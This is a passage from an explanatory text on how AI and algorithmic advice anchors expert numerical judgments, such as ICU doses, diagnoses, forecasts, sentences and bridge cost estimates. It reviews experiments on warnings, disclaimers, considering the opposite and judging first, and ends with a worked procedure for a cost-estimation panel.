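### Unsafe doses in intensive care

The anchors discussed so far came from sellers, prosecutors and experimenters. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how physicians respond when an AI system recommends a dangerous quantity.

Thirty-eight intensive care physicians took part in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, the physician chose an hourly dose of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation and chose again. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor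 for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

Physicians also said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe doses and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92 percent for unsafe doses also includes cases where physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the reasonable assumption that the colleague would have stopped the dose.

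So experts catch most extreme errors, but they also stop some safe recommendations. If they behaved the same way with a system whose recommendations were unsafe 5 percent of the time, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Physicians who see unsafe doses that rarely might also become less watchful than those in the experiment, where one in three recommendations was unsafe.

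Physicians can reject an absurd dose and still prescribe something closer to it than before. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. After a safe recommendation, physicians changed their fluid dose by an average of 80 millilitres an hour and their vasopressor dose by 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute. After an unsafe one, the fluid dose changed by 40 and the vasopressor dose by 0.08. In scenarios where the unsafe dose clearly moved prescriptions, there seemed to be no apparent shift among physicians who had not asked for help, so a senior colleague might have undone much of the shift.

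The 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking recordings looked at the AI screen 37 percent more often after an unsafe recommendation, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the chart and the monitor. They seem to have spotted the bad doses by comparing them with what they already knew. That works for a tenfold overdose but would do little to catch a dose 30 percent too high, which is well within the range colleagues prescribed for the same patient.

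The experiment could not test this, because it included no moderately wrong doses. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of "unsafe" may overstate how often physicians would stop a bad recommendation.

### Wrong answers with convincing citations

AI systems often give sources with their answers, and these can make a wrong answer look reasonable. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

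When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer in 34 percent of cases if none of the citations seemed to support it, and in 77 percent if at least one did. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 92 percent of cases if none of the citations seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 35 percent if at least one did.

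The last two figures are rough because they come from only 25 and 23 decisions. Every answer carried citations, and the comparison depends on how the physicians rated them. The researchers asked the physicians to rate the sources without considering whether the answer was correct, but those who already found an answer persuasive may have rated its sources more favorably. To show that the citation caused the switch, researchers would have to randomly attach supportive sources to some answers.

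The physicians were also right to pay attention to the sources, because the model was correct on 93 percent of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66 percent of the others. As with the engineer's tenth bridge, a usually reliable signal misled them when it failed.

These answers were diagnoses, treatments and other choices from a list, so a physician could only keep an answer or switch. An engineer can move a cost estimate part of the way toward the AI's, and the 77 and 35 percent figures don't measure how far a citation would shift it. But an AI system that estimates 700 million can cite a genuine contract for a bridge at that price, and the engineer may not notice that the bridge in the contract crossed a wider river.

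### Errors that look reasonable

Experts are likely to catch an estimate with an extra zero, a dose many times the usual one, or a completion date that falls before construction starts. They are more likely to catch a large error in familiar work than in work that is new to them.

Medium-sized errors may do the most harm. The engineer in the earlier example expects the bridge to cost 400 million, and we now assume she is right. If she dismisses the AI's estimate, she keeps her own figure. Otherwise, she moves as far as she did in that example. The chances in the second column are again invented.

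| AI estimate | Chance she takes it seriously | Error it adds if she does | Average error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 95% | 50 million | 48 million |
| 700 million | 60% | 120 million | 72 million |
| 2 billion | 5% | 240 million | 12 million |
| 7 billion | 1% | 330 million | 3 million |

The estimate of 700 million does the most harm of the four because it is well off the true cost but still believable. Small errors are usually more common, though. If the AI is 100 million too high on ten bridges for every one where it is 300 million too high, the smaller errors do more harm in total.

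Some wrong estimates will not surprise her. An AI system that leaves out the approach roads may return 330 million, with a sound breakdown of everything else. If the two estimates share an error because both rest on the same outdated contracts, she may take their agreement as a reason to stop checking.

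## Whether a machine's number pulls harder than a person's

An engineer might respond differently to an estimate of 700 million if she thought it came from a colleague rather than an AI system. Two well-known findings suggest opposite answers about which source would influence her more. In one, people abandoned a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, but in the other, people gave a number more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

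### Abandoning a model that makes mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to act as admissions officers at a business school. Participants read a past student's application data, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model built from the same data also made predictions.

In the first study, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results. Another group made 15 predictions and saw how accurate those were, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for the next ten students would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

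People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's on this task, and 90 to 97 percent larger on a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of those who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83 percent saw the model do better. Even they bet on it less often than people who had not seen its results, although the difference could have been chance in one of the four studies that made this comparison.

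Expectations may explain part of this. In one airline study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The model actually got about 6 right, and the people about 2. Losing some confidence in the model was therefore reasonable, but it didn't justify betting on the less accurate forecaster. People also seem to forgive human mistakes more easily. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, again found that people judged an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human ones.

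Participants in the 2015 studies had to accept the model's predictions entirely or not at all, so the results do not measure how far the predictions moved people's own estimates. An engineer could refuse to adopt an AI's estimate and still move 40 percent of the way toward it. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Modifying a forecast is closer to what an engineer does with an AI estimate.

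### Giving an algorithm more weight

In each of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants made an estimate, saw the same advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people, and could then revise their answer. Members of the public gave clearly more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, while national security professionals gave little weight to advice under either label. The table gives the average weight of advice.

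| What people estimated | Participants | Labelled as an algorithm's | Labelled as other people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attracted one stranger would be to another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The same man's weight, in a new sample | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgment, to predict the result for romantic attraction. On average, they expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

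The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Participants in the 2015 studies also preferred the model, or had no preference, before they saw any results. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without feedback, 88 percent of participants bet on the model over another participant, and 66 percent bet on it over themselves. The gap suggests that some apparent distrust of machines is attachment to one's own judgment.

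*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment on pension investments in which most participants moved toward the AI's recommendation but kept considerable weight on their first choice. People treat human advice in much the same way. No participants received human advice, so the experiment could not test for aversion to AI.

Which finding applies to an expert may depend on how soon she learns the outcome. A planner who forecasts weekly deliveries will soon see the software make mistakes, but an engineer who estimates the cost of a bridge may not learn the actual cost until after the ministry has replaced the model.

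It also matters whom the algorithm is compared with. The song experiment attributed advice either to an algorithm or to 275 other participants. People may reasonably expect an algorithm to outperform members of the public, so their preference for it is weak evidence of how an AI system would fare against an experienced colleague. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* addresses this problem in an experiment on X-rays. The researchers first attributed the human advice to other participants, then to trained radiologists, and expected the second label to make people favour the human more.

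The type of task may also matter. Qin and colleagues, whose meta-analysis of 163 studies MIT Sloan summarises, propose that people favour AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the answer to an individual. People are averse to AI if either condition fails, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. On this account, an engineer might welcome an AI's estimate of a bridge's cost, while a juror would prefer a judge's opinion on a prison sentence.

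### Forecasting Olympic matches

*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with a human expert and used numerical estimates. In the days before the 2024 Olympics, 273 people estimated a given team's probability of winning in a series of men's football, handball or field hockey matches. The researchers recruited many of them through coaches, teams and sports mailing lists, and the median participant rated their own expertise at 7 out of 10.

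For each match, a participant saw either no number or a probability that supposedly came from an AI or an expert. The researchers had actually produced these numbers by estimating a realistic probability from betting odds on the tournament winner, then raising or lowering it. The high and low values were about 15 points apart on average, and either could be labeled as the AI's or the expert's. Participants gave their own probability and rated how sure they were. The researchers dropped two matches because of errors in the questionnaire, leaving 70.

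Estimates were 4.75 points higher after a high number than after a low one, which gives an anchoring index of roughly 0.3. The effect was about 5.4 points under the AI label and 4.1 under the expert label, but the 1.32-point difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was about −0.5 to 3.1 points, so the effect under the AI label could have been anywhere from slightly weaker than under the expert label to about twice as strong.

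The AI label raised participants' confidence in their forecasts by 0.1 on a six-point scale, a small but statistically significant increase. The increase was unjustified, because the numbers under the two labels were equally good. In Logg and colleagues' first photograph experiment, participants' confidence also rose more when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm.

At the end, 29 percent of participants said the expert had helped most, 17 percent said the AI had and 51 percent said neither had. The table shows how many percentage points each group's estimates moved, along with the figures for self-rated expertise.

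| Participants | Effect of high against low number | Extra effect under the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.75 | 1.32 |
| Called the AI most helpful | 8.64 | 5.36 |
| Called the expert most helpful | 5.88 | 0.23 |
| Called neither helpful | 2.70 | 0.64 |
| Rated own expertise 7 or higher | 4.13 | 1.68 |
| Rated own expertise 6 or lower | 5.86 | 0.47 |

People who called neither source helpful still moved 2.70 points, an index of about 0.18. Supporters of the distortion view could cite this as influence that people do not notice. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest hindsight may have played a part, since participants may have believed they would have given the same answers anyway. The extra effect of the AI label was significant only among people who called the AI most helpful, but they answered that question after making their forecasts, so having relied on the AI may have led them to call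 it helpful.

The expertise figures fit the idea that knowledge weakens anchoring, but they are exploratory. Wunderlich and colleagues did not test whether the two groups differed reliably, and participants may have misjudged their own expertise. The effect varied more between sports, from 2.95 points in handball to 6.69 in field hockey, than between the expertise groups.

The low numbers caused most of the shift in estimates, because the high ones were close to participants' unaided guesses. Those guesses were too high, presumably because people forgot that some matches end in a draw. Estimates averaged about 52 percent after high numbers and 47.5 percent after low ones, while the betting odds for the same matches implied about 45 percent. The numbers that the researchers had deliberately set too low therefore made the average forecast more realistic, because they offset part of the participants'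 overestimate.

The lack of a clear difference between the labels could mean that participants trusted the two sources equally, or that some did not believe the labels. Their answers also had no consequences for them, so they may have had little reason to think about the source. Still, Wunderlich and colleagues cite another experiment on football predictions with a similar result, and Liu and Sinchaisri found no reliable difference in their forecasting game between numbers labelled as coming from an AI and those labelled as coming from a human expert.

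### Judges and AI in Japanese murder cases

Sentencing should be a harder test for AI, because many people think mercy requires human understanding. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which 1,735 and 1,731 Japanese lay people acted as jurors.

In the first experiment, participants read about a woman who had strangled her husband in his sleep. In one version he had regularly beaten her, and in the other she was fed up with him and his chronic illness. In the second experiment, a man had killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house. An experienced judge and an AI trained on case law always disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants gave their own view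 on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

Watamura and colleagues found that it made no detectable difference who had recommended what, although they had expected participants to side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances. The circumstances had a large effect, lowering the average rating from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second.

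Because the judge and the AI always disagreed, this result could mean either that they had equal influence or that neither had any. A participant who would have answered 5 without advice would still answer 5 if the judge's call for prison moved her up one point and the AI's call for leniency moved her down one, or if she ignored both. A group that saw no recommendations, or only one, would have helped to separate these explanations.

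The experiments are also weak evidence about numerical anchors, since neither the judge nor the AI proposed a number of years. About half the participants failed at least one question checking that they had read the case properly, leaving 787 and 860 people in the main analyses. Watamura and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Hayashi and colleagues in which mock jurors deferred to sentencing requests from both human experts and AI, but more to the experts in crucial decisions involving heavier sentences. The evidence on sentencing is therefore mixed, and none of it comes from professional judges.

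### What a label leaves out

A label experiment keeps the number the same and changes only its supposed source. The advice is equally accurate in both conditions, so if people move further toward the number under one label, the difference must come from what they believe about that source. This design is right for testing whether the word "AI" changes how much the number influences people. But an AI system at work differs from a colleague in more than name, and people's beliefs about AI change. The "algorithm" in Logg and colleagues' experiments was an average of people's guesses, and the model in the 2015 studies was a statistical formula. In 2026, the label "AI" suggests something far more capable.

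A system's track record could easily matter more than its label. Participants in the Olympic experiment did not know how accurate the AI or the expert had been, but an engineer may remember that the software's estimate for the last bridge was 200 million too low. The 2015 studies suggest that she would hold this against the software more than against a colleague who had made the same mistake.

A language model also usually explains its answer, and the explanation can persuade people however the source is labelled. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often. But donations did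 not differ between the three groups. This suggests that trust in an adviser is not a reliable measure of the adviser's influence, though people may hold firmer views about giving to charity than about the cost of an unbuilt bridge.

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) varied the label and the style of advice separately. People rated the overall quality of the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it had an expert label than when it had none. When all the advice had an AI label, people found expert-written advice more readable and less misleading than AI-written advice. The study did not measure whether the advice changed anyone's estimates.

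Experts' beliefs about who wrote a piece of advice may affect how they judge it, even when those beliefs are wrong. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI-written advice from expert-written advice, yet about 94 percent preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. But they were guessing at the source, so they may have attributed the advice they liked best to an expert.

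Official standing is even harder to reproduce with a label. People judge the organisation behind an AI system as well as the system itself. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a retirement investment experiment in which people's use of AI advice depended on how expert and trustworthy they considered the firm providing it. A ministry's approved cost model might therefore influence an engineer more than a chatbot giving the same figure would. She may also have to justify any departure from the model in writing, as Virginia's judges do, which would give her a reason to stay close to its estimate even if she trusted a colleague's more.

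## Whether warnings and other safeguards reduce the pull

An organisation that gives its engineers an approved cost model can also try to protect them from the model's mistakes. The easiest safeguard is a warning, which an engineer only has to keep in mind. Other safeguards require her to argue against the model's figure, or to record her own before she sees it. These take more of her time and have mostly worked better in experiments, but they can also make her less responsive to a good estimate.

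### Warnings about anchoring

Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, asked 408 psychology students how many physicians the local phone book listed. One group saw no anchor. The other groups copied down a large ID number and said whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians. Seven of these groups also read that a number in someone's head can influence later answers, and that they should try to prevent this. The warnings came at different points, and most stated which way the number would push answers.

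| Students | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Saw no ID number | 219 |
| Saw the ID number and had not yet read a warning | 745 |
| Read beforehand that large numbers raise estimates (three groups) | 487, 501 and 539 |
| Read beforehand, wrongly, that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |

Every group that saw the ID number gave significantly higher estimates than the group that did not, whatever warning it read. The three groups with a correct early warning averaged about 509, so the warning may have removed nearly half of the effect. The experiment could not establish this, because answers varied widely and no two of the anchored groups differed significantly. Later researchers have often concluded from the experiment that warnings do nothing. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which was much larger, found that debiasing instructions reduced anchoring.

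The students also seem to have corrected in whichever direction the warning pointed. Those who read the false warning gave higher estimates than those who read the true one, although the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results. A warning that AI cost estimates run high would therefore do harm in a year when the estimates run low.

Telling people that a number is random does not remove the anchoring effect either, as the German judges and prosecutors showed when they sentenced the shoplifter. Such a warning would also be false for most AI estimates.

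Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, suggested that warnings might work for some anchors and not for others. A person guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from a self-generated anchor, the freezing point of water, knowing that it is wrong, and adjust. In their two experiments, warnings and payments for accuracy changed answers that began from self-generated anchors, but not answers that followed a number supplied by the experimenter. An AI's estimate is a supplied number, so even these results give an engineer little reason to expect warnings to help. The benefit for self-generated anchors has also not replicated well. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, found no benefit from warnings for either type of anchor, and FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment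 Heuristic* lists another failed replication from 2021.

### Why knowing about the bias is not enough

Wilson and colleagues argue that people can correct a biased judgment only if they know about the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answer. People can learn from a warning that the bias exists and sometimes its direction, but not its size.

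Suppose an engineer sees an AI estimate of 700 million, settles on 520 million, and then learns about anchoring. To correct for it, she would need to know what she would have said without the AI, which she can't find out. If she would have said 400 million, the AI estimate moved her by 120 million. If she would have said 500 million, it moved her by only 20 million, and subtracting 120 million would be an overcorrection that left her 100 million below her unaided judgment. She may also be wrong to lower her figure at all. If her unaided figure was 400 million and the AI estimate should get a weight of 0.8, she should have ended at 640 million, and lowering her figure in response to the warning would take her further from that.

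People's guesses about their own susceptibility to anchoring are unreliable. On a scale where 5 meant "no effect", the students in the phone book experiment rated the number's influence on themselves at 5.23 and on other people at 5.53. Those who reported no effect on themselves still gave an average estimate of 365 physicians, compared with 219 in the group that saw no number.

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* that people are typically unsure which way to adjust from a number someone gives them, and often believe they have already moved too far from it. Trying harder to be accurate moved them further from the anchor only when they were certain of the direction. The metastudy found that information about direction made little difference, so certainty about direction may help only people who are also motivated to use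 it.

### Disclaimers on AI answers

Many AI products carry a notice that the system can make mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested such a notice on numerical estimates. Their 400 online participants guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar, read advice from GPT-4o, and guessed again. The researchers picked the advice at random from five levels, ranging from far too low to far too high. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw the model's least certain words in red or pink, and a third saw the model's calculation without the final number.

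Participants gave the advice significantly less weight when it came with the disclaimer or lacked the final number, but their estimates were no more accurate. None of the changes made them better at telling good advice from bad. Across all the groups, the average error was 45.7 percent before the advice and 47.0 percent after it. It would have been 29.0 percent if participants had always chosen whichever was closer to the truth, their initial estimate or the advice. The coloured words had the least effect on reliance and made people less willing to adopt advice that would have helped them.

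The disclaimer worked better on logic questions from a law school entrance test, where it helped people follow right answers and reject wrong ones, possibly because a logic question contains everything needed to check the advice. People estimating the number of beans in a jar can't see the ones in the middle. If so, a reminder to verify an AI's cost estimate is useful when the engineer can see the quantities and unit prices behind it.

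Each participant saw the disclaimer at most four times, but an engineer who sees the same sentence under every answer for a year will probably stop reading it. Bo and colleagues call this problem alarm fatigue.

Even if people keep reading it, a notice that is the same for every estimate can reduce their reliance on good estimates as well as bad ones. Suppose it lowers the weight an engineer gives the AI's estimate from 0.5 to 0.4, and her own typical error is 20 million. If the AI's typical error is 40 million, the notice cuts her final error from 22.4 million to 20 million, but if the AI's typical error is 10 million, it raises her final error from 11.2 million to 12.6 million.

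### Ranges and past errors

A range could avoid this flaw, because it can be wide for one bridge and narrow for the next. The engineer can also use it to calculate how much weight to give the AI's estimate. Suppose the AI estimates 700 million and gives a range of 572 to 828 million that should contain the final cost 80 percent of the time. If the AI's errors follow a bell curve, an 80 percent range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the AI's typical error is 128 ÷ 1.28, or 100 million. An engineer whose own typical error is 150 million should then give the AI's estimate a weight of 0.69. If her original estimate was 400 million, her revised estimate would be 608 million.

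This assumes that the AI's 80 percent ranges contain 80 percent of outcomes. Suppose the records show that only half of past bridges finished inside them. The range then extends only 0.67 standard deviations each way, so the typical error is about 190 million. The benchmark weight falls to 0.38 and her final estimate to 515 million. Checking the range against the records changes her estimate by 93 million, which is more than most warnings could be expected to change it.

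Experts seem unlikely to use a range in this way, since neither the general practitioners nor the radiologists made good use of information about their systems' accuracy. The top of a range may also act as an anchor, particularly for someone whose job is to keep the money from running out. An organisation that wants its staff to use past errors would do better to calculate the weight for them.

### Listing reasons against the number

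Another safeguard is to ask experts to explain why the number might be wrong, which psychologists call considering the opposite. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested it on 60 German car mechanics and dealers, most of whom had more than ten years' experience. A researcher posing as a customer showed each expert a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. He also told half the experts that a friend had called this price too high (or too low), and asked them what argued against the price. Then he asked all the experts for their own valuation.

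| Customer's figure | Average valuation, no reasons | Average valuation after reasons against the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |

The gap between the two groups shrank from 1,043 marks to 347, lowering the anchoring index from 0.47 to 0.16. This is the best result for any safeguard tested on experts working in their own trade with the object in front of them.

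It is less clear that the valuations improved. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks for a sale to a dealer and 4,500 for a purchase from one. Giving reasons against the low figure brought the average closer to that range, but giving reasons against the high figure took it from inside the range to below it. The friend's opinion was also a second piece of advice pointing away from the first, so some mechanics may have been swayed by that opinion rather than by the reasons they came up with.

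The researchers' second experiment shows why listing reasons can overcorrect. They asked 31 students for the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Each student first compared the chance with 20 or 80 percent, knowing the number was random. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none. Arguments for the event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever number the student had seen. The arguments had no detectable effect on the gap between estimates made after the high and low anchors.

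Giving reasons against a number therefore seems to shift estimates in one direction, which offsets the anchor if the shift is about the right size. In this experiment the shift was too large. Students who saw 80 percent and argued against the event were 0.26 standard deviations below average, while those who saw 20 percent and argued for it were 0.12 above. This is the reverse of the order anchoring would produce, though with about ten students in each group it could be chance. Mussweiler and colleagues themselves note that the technique can distort a judgment that was already accurate.

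In *Designing to Debias* (2020), Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues ran a larger version online with 1,221 British public managers and employees. After seeing a high or low number, participants set the maximum number of days for answering citizens' emails and rated an employee's performance out of 100. Before answering, half had to type two reasons why the number they saw was too high or too low.

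| Judgment | Gap between high and low groups, no reasons | Gap after two reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Performance rating | 18.6 | 9.8 |

Giving reasons removed about a third of the gap in the first task and nearly half in the second. The effect was uneven. For example, managers who saw the high number of days did not significantly lower their answers after giving reasons, while other employees did. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two reasons because a person who struggles to find ten may conclude that the number was right. In their informal trials, people found the first two easy and slowed down at the third.

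Neither task had a correct answer, so a smaller gap does not prove better judgment. The instructions also stated whether the number was too high or too low. An engineer looking at an AI estimate of 700 million does not know this, and an organisation that asks her only why it might be too high is assuming that it is. Asking for reasons in both directions is safer, but the effect would be smaller than in the experiments, since part of that effect probably came from the one-sided question.

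### Decision support for property valuers

Software can build several safeguards into an expert's ordinary work. In *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems*, Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How (2019) gave 42 South African valuers and 46 students the file on a fictitious office building in Cape Town. The file mentioned a low asking price of 11 million rand. About half the participants valued the building in a plain spreadsheet. The others used a spreadsheet that led them through each step, displayed comparable data, and flagged implausible entries. At the end, it showed an explanation of anchoring and a slider for changing the final value.

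The standard deviation of the valuations was slightly lower with the extra support (1.98 million rand compared with 2.16 million), but the difference was far from statistically significant. Of the 41 people who saw the explanation of anchoring, 16 changed their valuation, and 9 of those moved it toward the asking price. Evans and colleagues suspect that the explanation was confusing. Some participants may also have taken it as a reminder to consider the asking price.

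They nevertheless conclude that the tool can help reduce the bias, which their figures do not show. No group valued the building without seeing the asking price, so the experiment could not measure anchoring directly. The average valuation was 13.37 million rand with the tool and 13.91 million without it, so the group with the tool was, if anything, closer to the asking price.

Evans and colleagues also review three earlier experiments with mixed results. A system that George and colleagues built in 2000 did not weaken anchoring, and neither did a warning by itself. Tidwell and Gallimore had more success in 2014 by giving valuers of industrial land a commercial database of comparable sales. In 2017, Lausberg and Dust found less variation among German valuers who used a full support system, but a version with only a warning and a slider was less convincing. The results may differ because comparable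 sales narrow the range of values a valuer can defend, which a warning does not do.

### Estimating before seeing the AI's number

An engineer who records her own estimate before seeing the AI's knows what she would have said without the AI. She can also see how far apart the two estimates are, and a wide gap is evidence that one of them is badly wrong.

A milder safeguard is to read the file before seeing the number. In a preregistered study in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people made eight numerical estimates. Their answers were about half of the way from the anchor to the truth when they saw the anchor before the information about the quantity, and about two thirds of the way when they saw it afterwards. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the exact figures need caution because the reported effect size of 0.52 does not match the reported averages and standard deviations, which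 imply about 0.8.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the effect of making a full choice before seeing an AI's recommendation. In the study, 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, each from four options. One group chose, saw the recommendation, and then chose again; another saw the recommendation before choosing; and a third never saw one. Half of the recommendations matched the best answers agreed on by a panel of seven experts, and the other half contained a plausible mistake that the researcher had written in.

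| Recommendation | Correct when judging first | Correct when seeing the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging before seeing the AI's advice cut the share of answers that fully copied a misleading recommendation from 46.8 to 25.8 percent. With misleading advice, trainees who judged first did about as well as those without any AI, while trainees who saw the AI first did worse. Judging first also reduced overconfidence under misleading advice, where average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17 percentage points among those who judged first and by 32 points among those who saw the AI first.

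The loss from judging first when the advice is good is harder to estimate. The unadjusted loss was one point, which would make judging first worthwhile unless the AI was right more than about 94 percent of the time. After adjusting for the trainees' performance before the experiment, however, the best estimate is nearer five points, and the break-even accuracy falls to about 78 percent. At the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, the loss is about 12 points and the break-even accuracy is 57 percent. These calculations assume that all mistakes are equally serious, and they show that the case for judging first weakens as AI systems improve.

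The experiment used recommendations rather than numerical estimates, so trainees could not move partway toward the advice. The trainees were also students, and half of the advice they saw was bad, far more than a good system would give. Yan notes that the groups differed in more than the order of events, because only those who judged first had to produce their own answer before seeing any advice.

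With numbers, the main danger is that people become attached to their first figure and discount good advice, as they usually do in judge-advisor experiments. The table shows the trade-off for an engineer whose typical error is 20 million. The AI's typical error is 10 million on nine bridges in ten and 60 million on the tenth. The entries are the engineer's typical final errors in millions, assuming she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.7 if she sees it first and 0.4 if she has already committed to her own.

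| Bridges | AI's estimate first | Own estimate first |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary bridges | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| The tenth bridge | 42.4 | 26.8 |
| All ten | 16.0 | 14.7 |

Recording her own figure first makes her less accurate on nine bridges out of ten but more accurate overall. If the AI failed on only one bridge in twenty, she would do better overall by seeing its estimate first, with an error of 13.1 million, compared with 13.7 million if she recorded her own first. An organisation that cares most about avoiding a disaster might still accept the larger error.

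Keeping first estimates private could preserve their benefit while limiting attachment to them, because people probably find it easier to abandon a figure that nobody else has seen. Someone other than the engineer can calculate the combined estimate, using a weight based on past errors, and ask her to explain any departure from it.

### A procedure for a cost panel

Suppose five engineers have to estimate the cost of a bridge. They agree in writing on what the figure covers, such as whether it includes land and design. A clerk then asks the AI the same question without mentioning anyone's opinion, so that the AI doesn't repeat the panel's own guess. The engineers read the file and privately record an estimate and a range. They should have plenty of time, since Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists' unaided estimates were worse under a ten-second limit. The engineers' estimates average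 430 million.

The clerk now reveals the AI's estimate of 700 million, its range of 572 to 828 million, and the record showing that its typical error is actually 190 million. The panel's averages have typically been wrong by 100 million. If the two sets of errors are independent, the benchmark weight on the AI is 10,000 ÷ 46,100, or 0.22, and the combined estimate is 489 million. If the panel and the AI have tended to make the same mistakes, the weight should be even lower.

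Before any discussion, each engineer writes two reasons why the AI's figure might be too high and two why it might be too low, then privately revises her estimate. All figures in the table except the weights are in millions.

| Engineer | First estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 | 460 | 0.25 |
| B | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| C | 420 | 560 | 0.50 |
| D | 450 | 500 | 0.20 |
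| E | 500 | 700 | 1 |
| Average | 430 | 524 | 0.39 |

The panel's final figure is 35 million above the combined estimate that the records support. Nearly all the excess comes from engineer E, who copied the AI's estimate. If she had used a weight of 0.22, the average would have been about 493 million. She may have a good reason, such as knowledge of the riverbed that the others lack, and the chair can check her written reasons for it. The panel can then discuss them and either keep 489 million or explain in writing why it prefers another figure.

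The last step is an audit when the costs are known. One bridge cannot show whether the panel gave the AI too much weight, because a bad weight sometimes gives a lucky answer. Over many bridges, the single weight that would have produced the smallest squared errors is:

best weight in hindsight = sum of (AI − first) × (actual − first) ÷ sum of (AI − first)²

"First" is the panel's average before it saw the AI's estimate, and "actual" is the final cost. The same formula with the panel's final estimate in place of the actual cost gives the weight that the panel really used. Here are three invented bridges, in millions:

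| Bridge | First | AI | Panel's final estimate | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 700 | 524 | 490 |
| 2 | 300 | 280 | 290 | 290 |
| 3 | 500 | 600 | 540 | 580 |

The best weight was 0.29 and the panel used 0.36, so it moved slightly too far. Three bridges are much too few for a real audit, especially because the wide gap on the first bridge makes up almost nine tenths of the denominator. A ministry could add smaller projects, or compare the estimates with contractors' bids, which are available years before the final cost is known.

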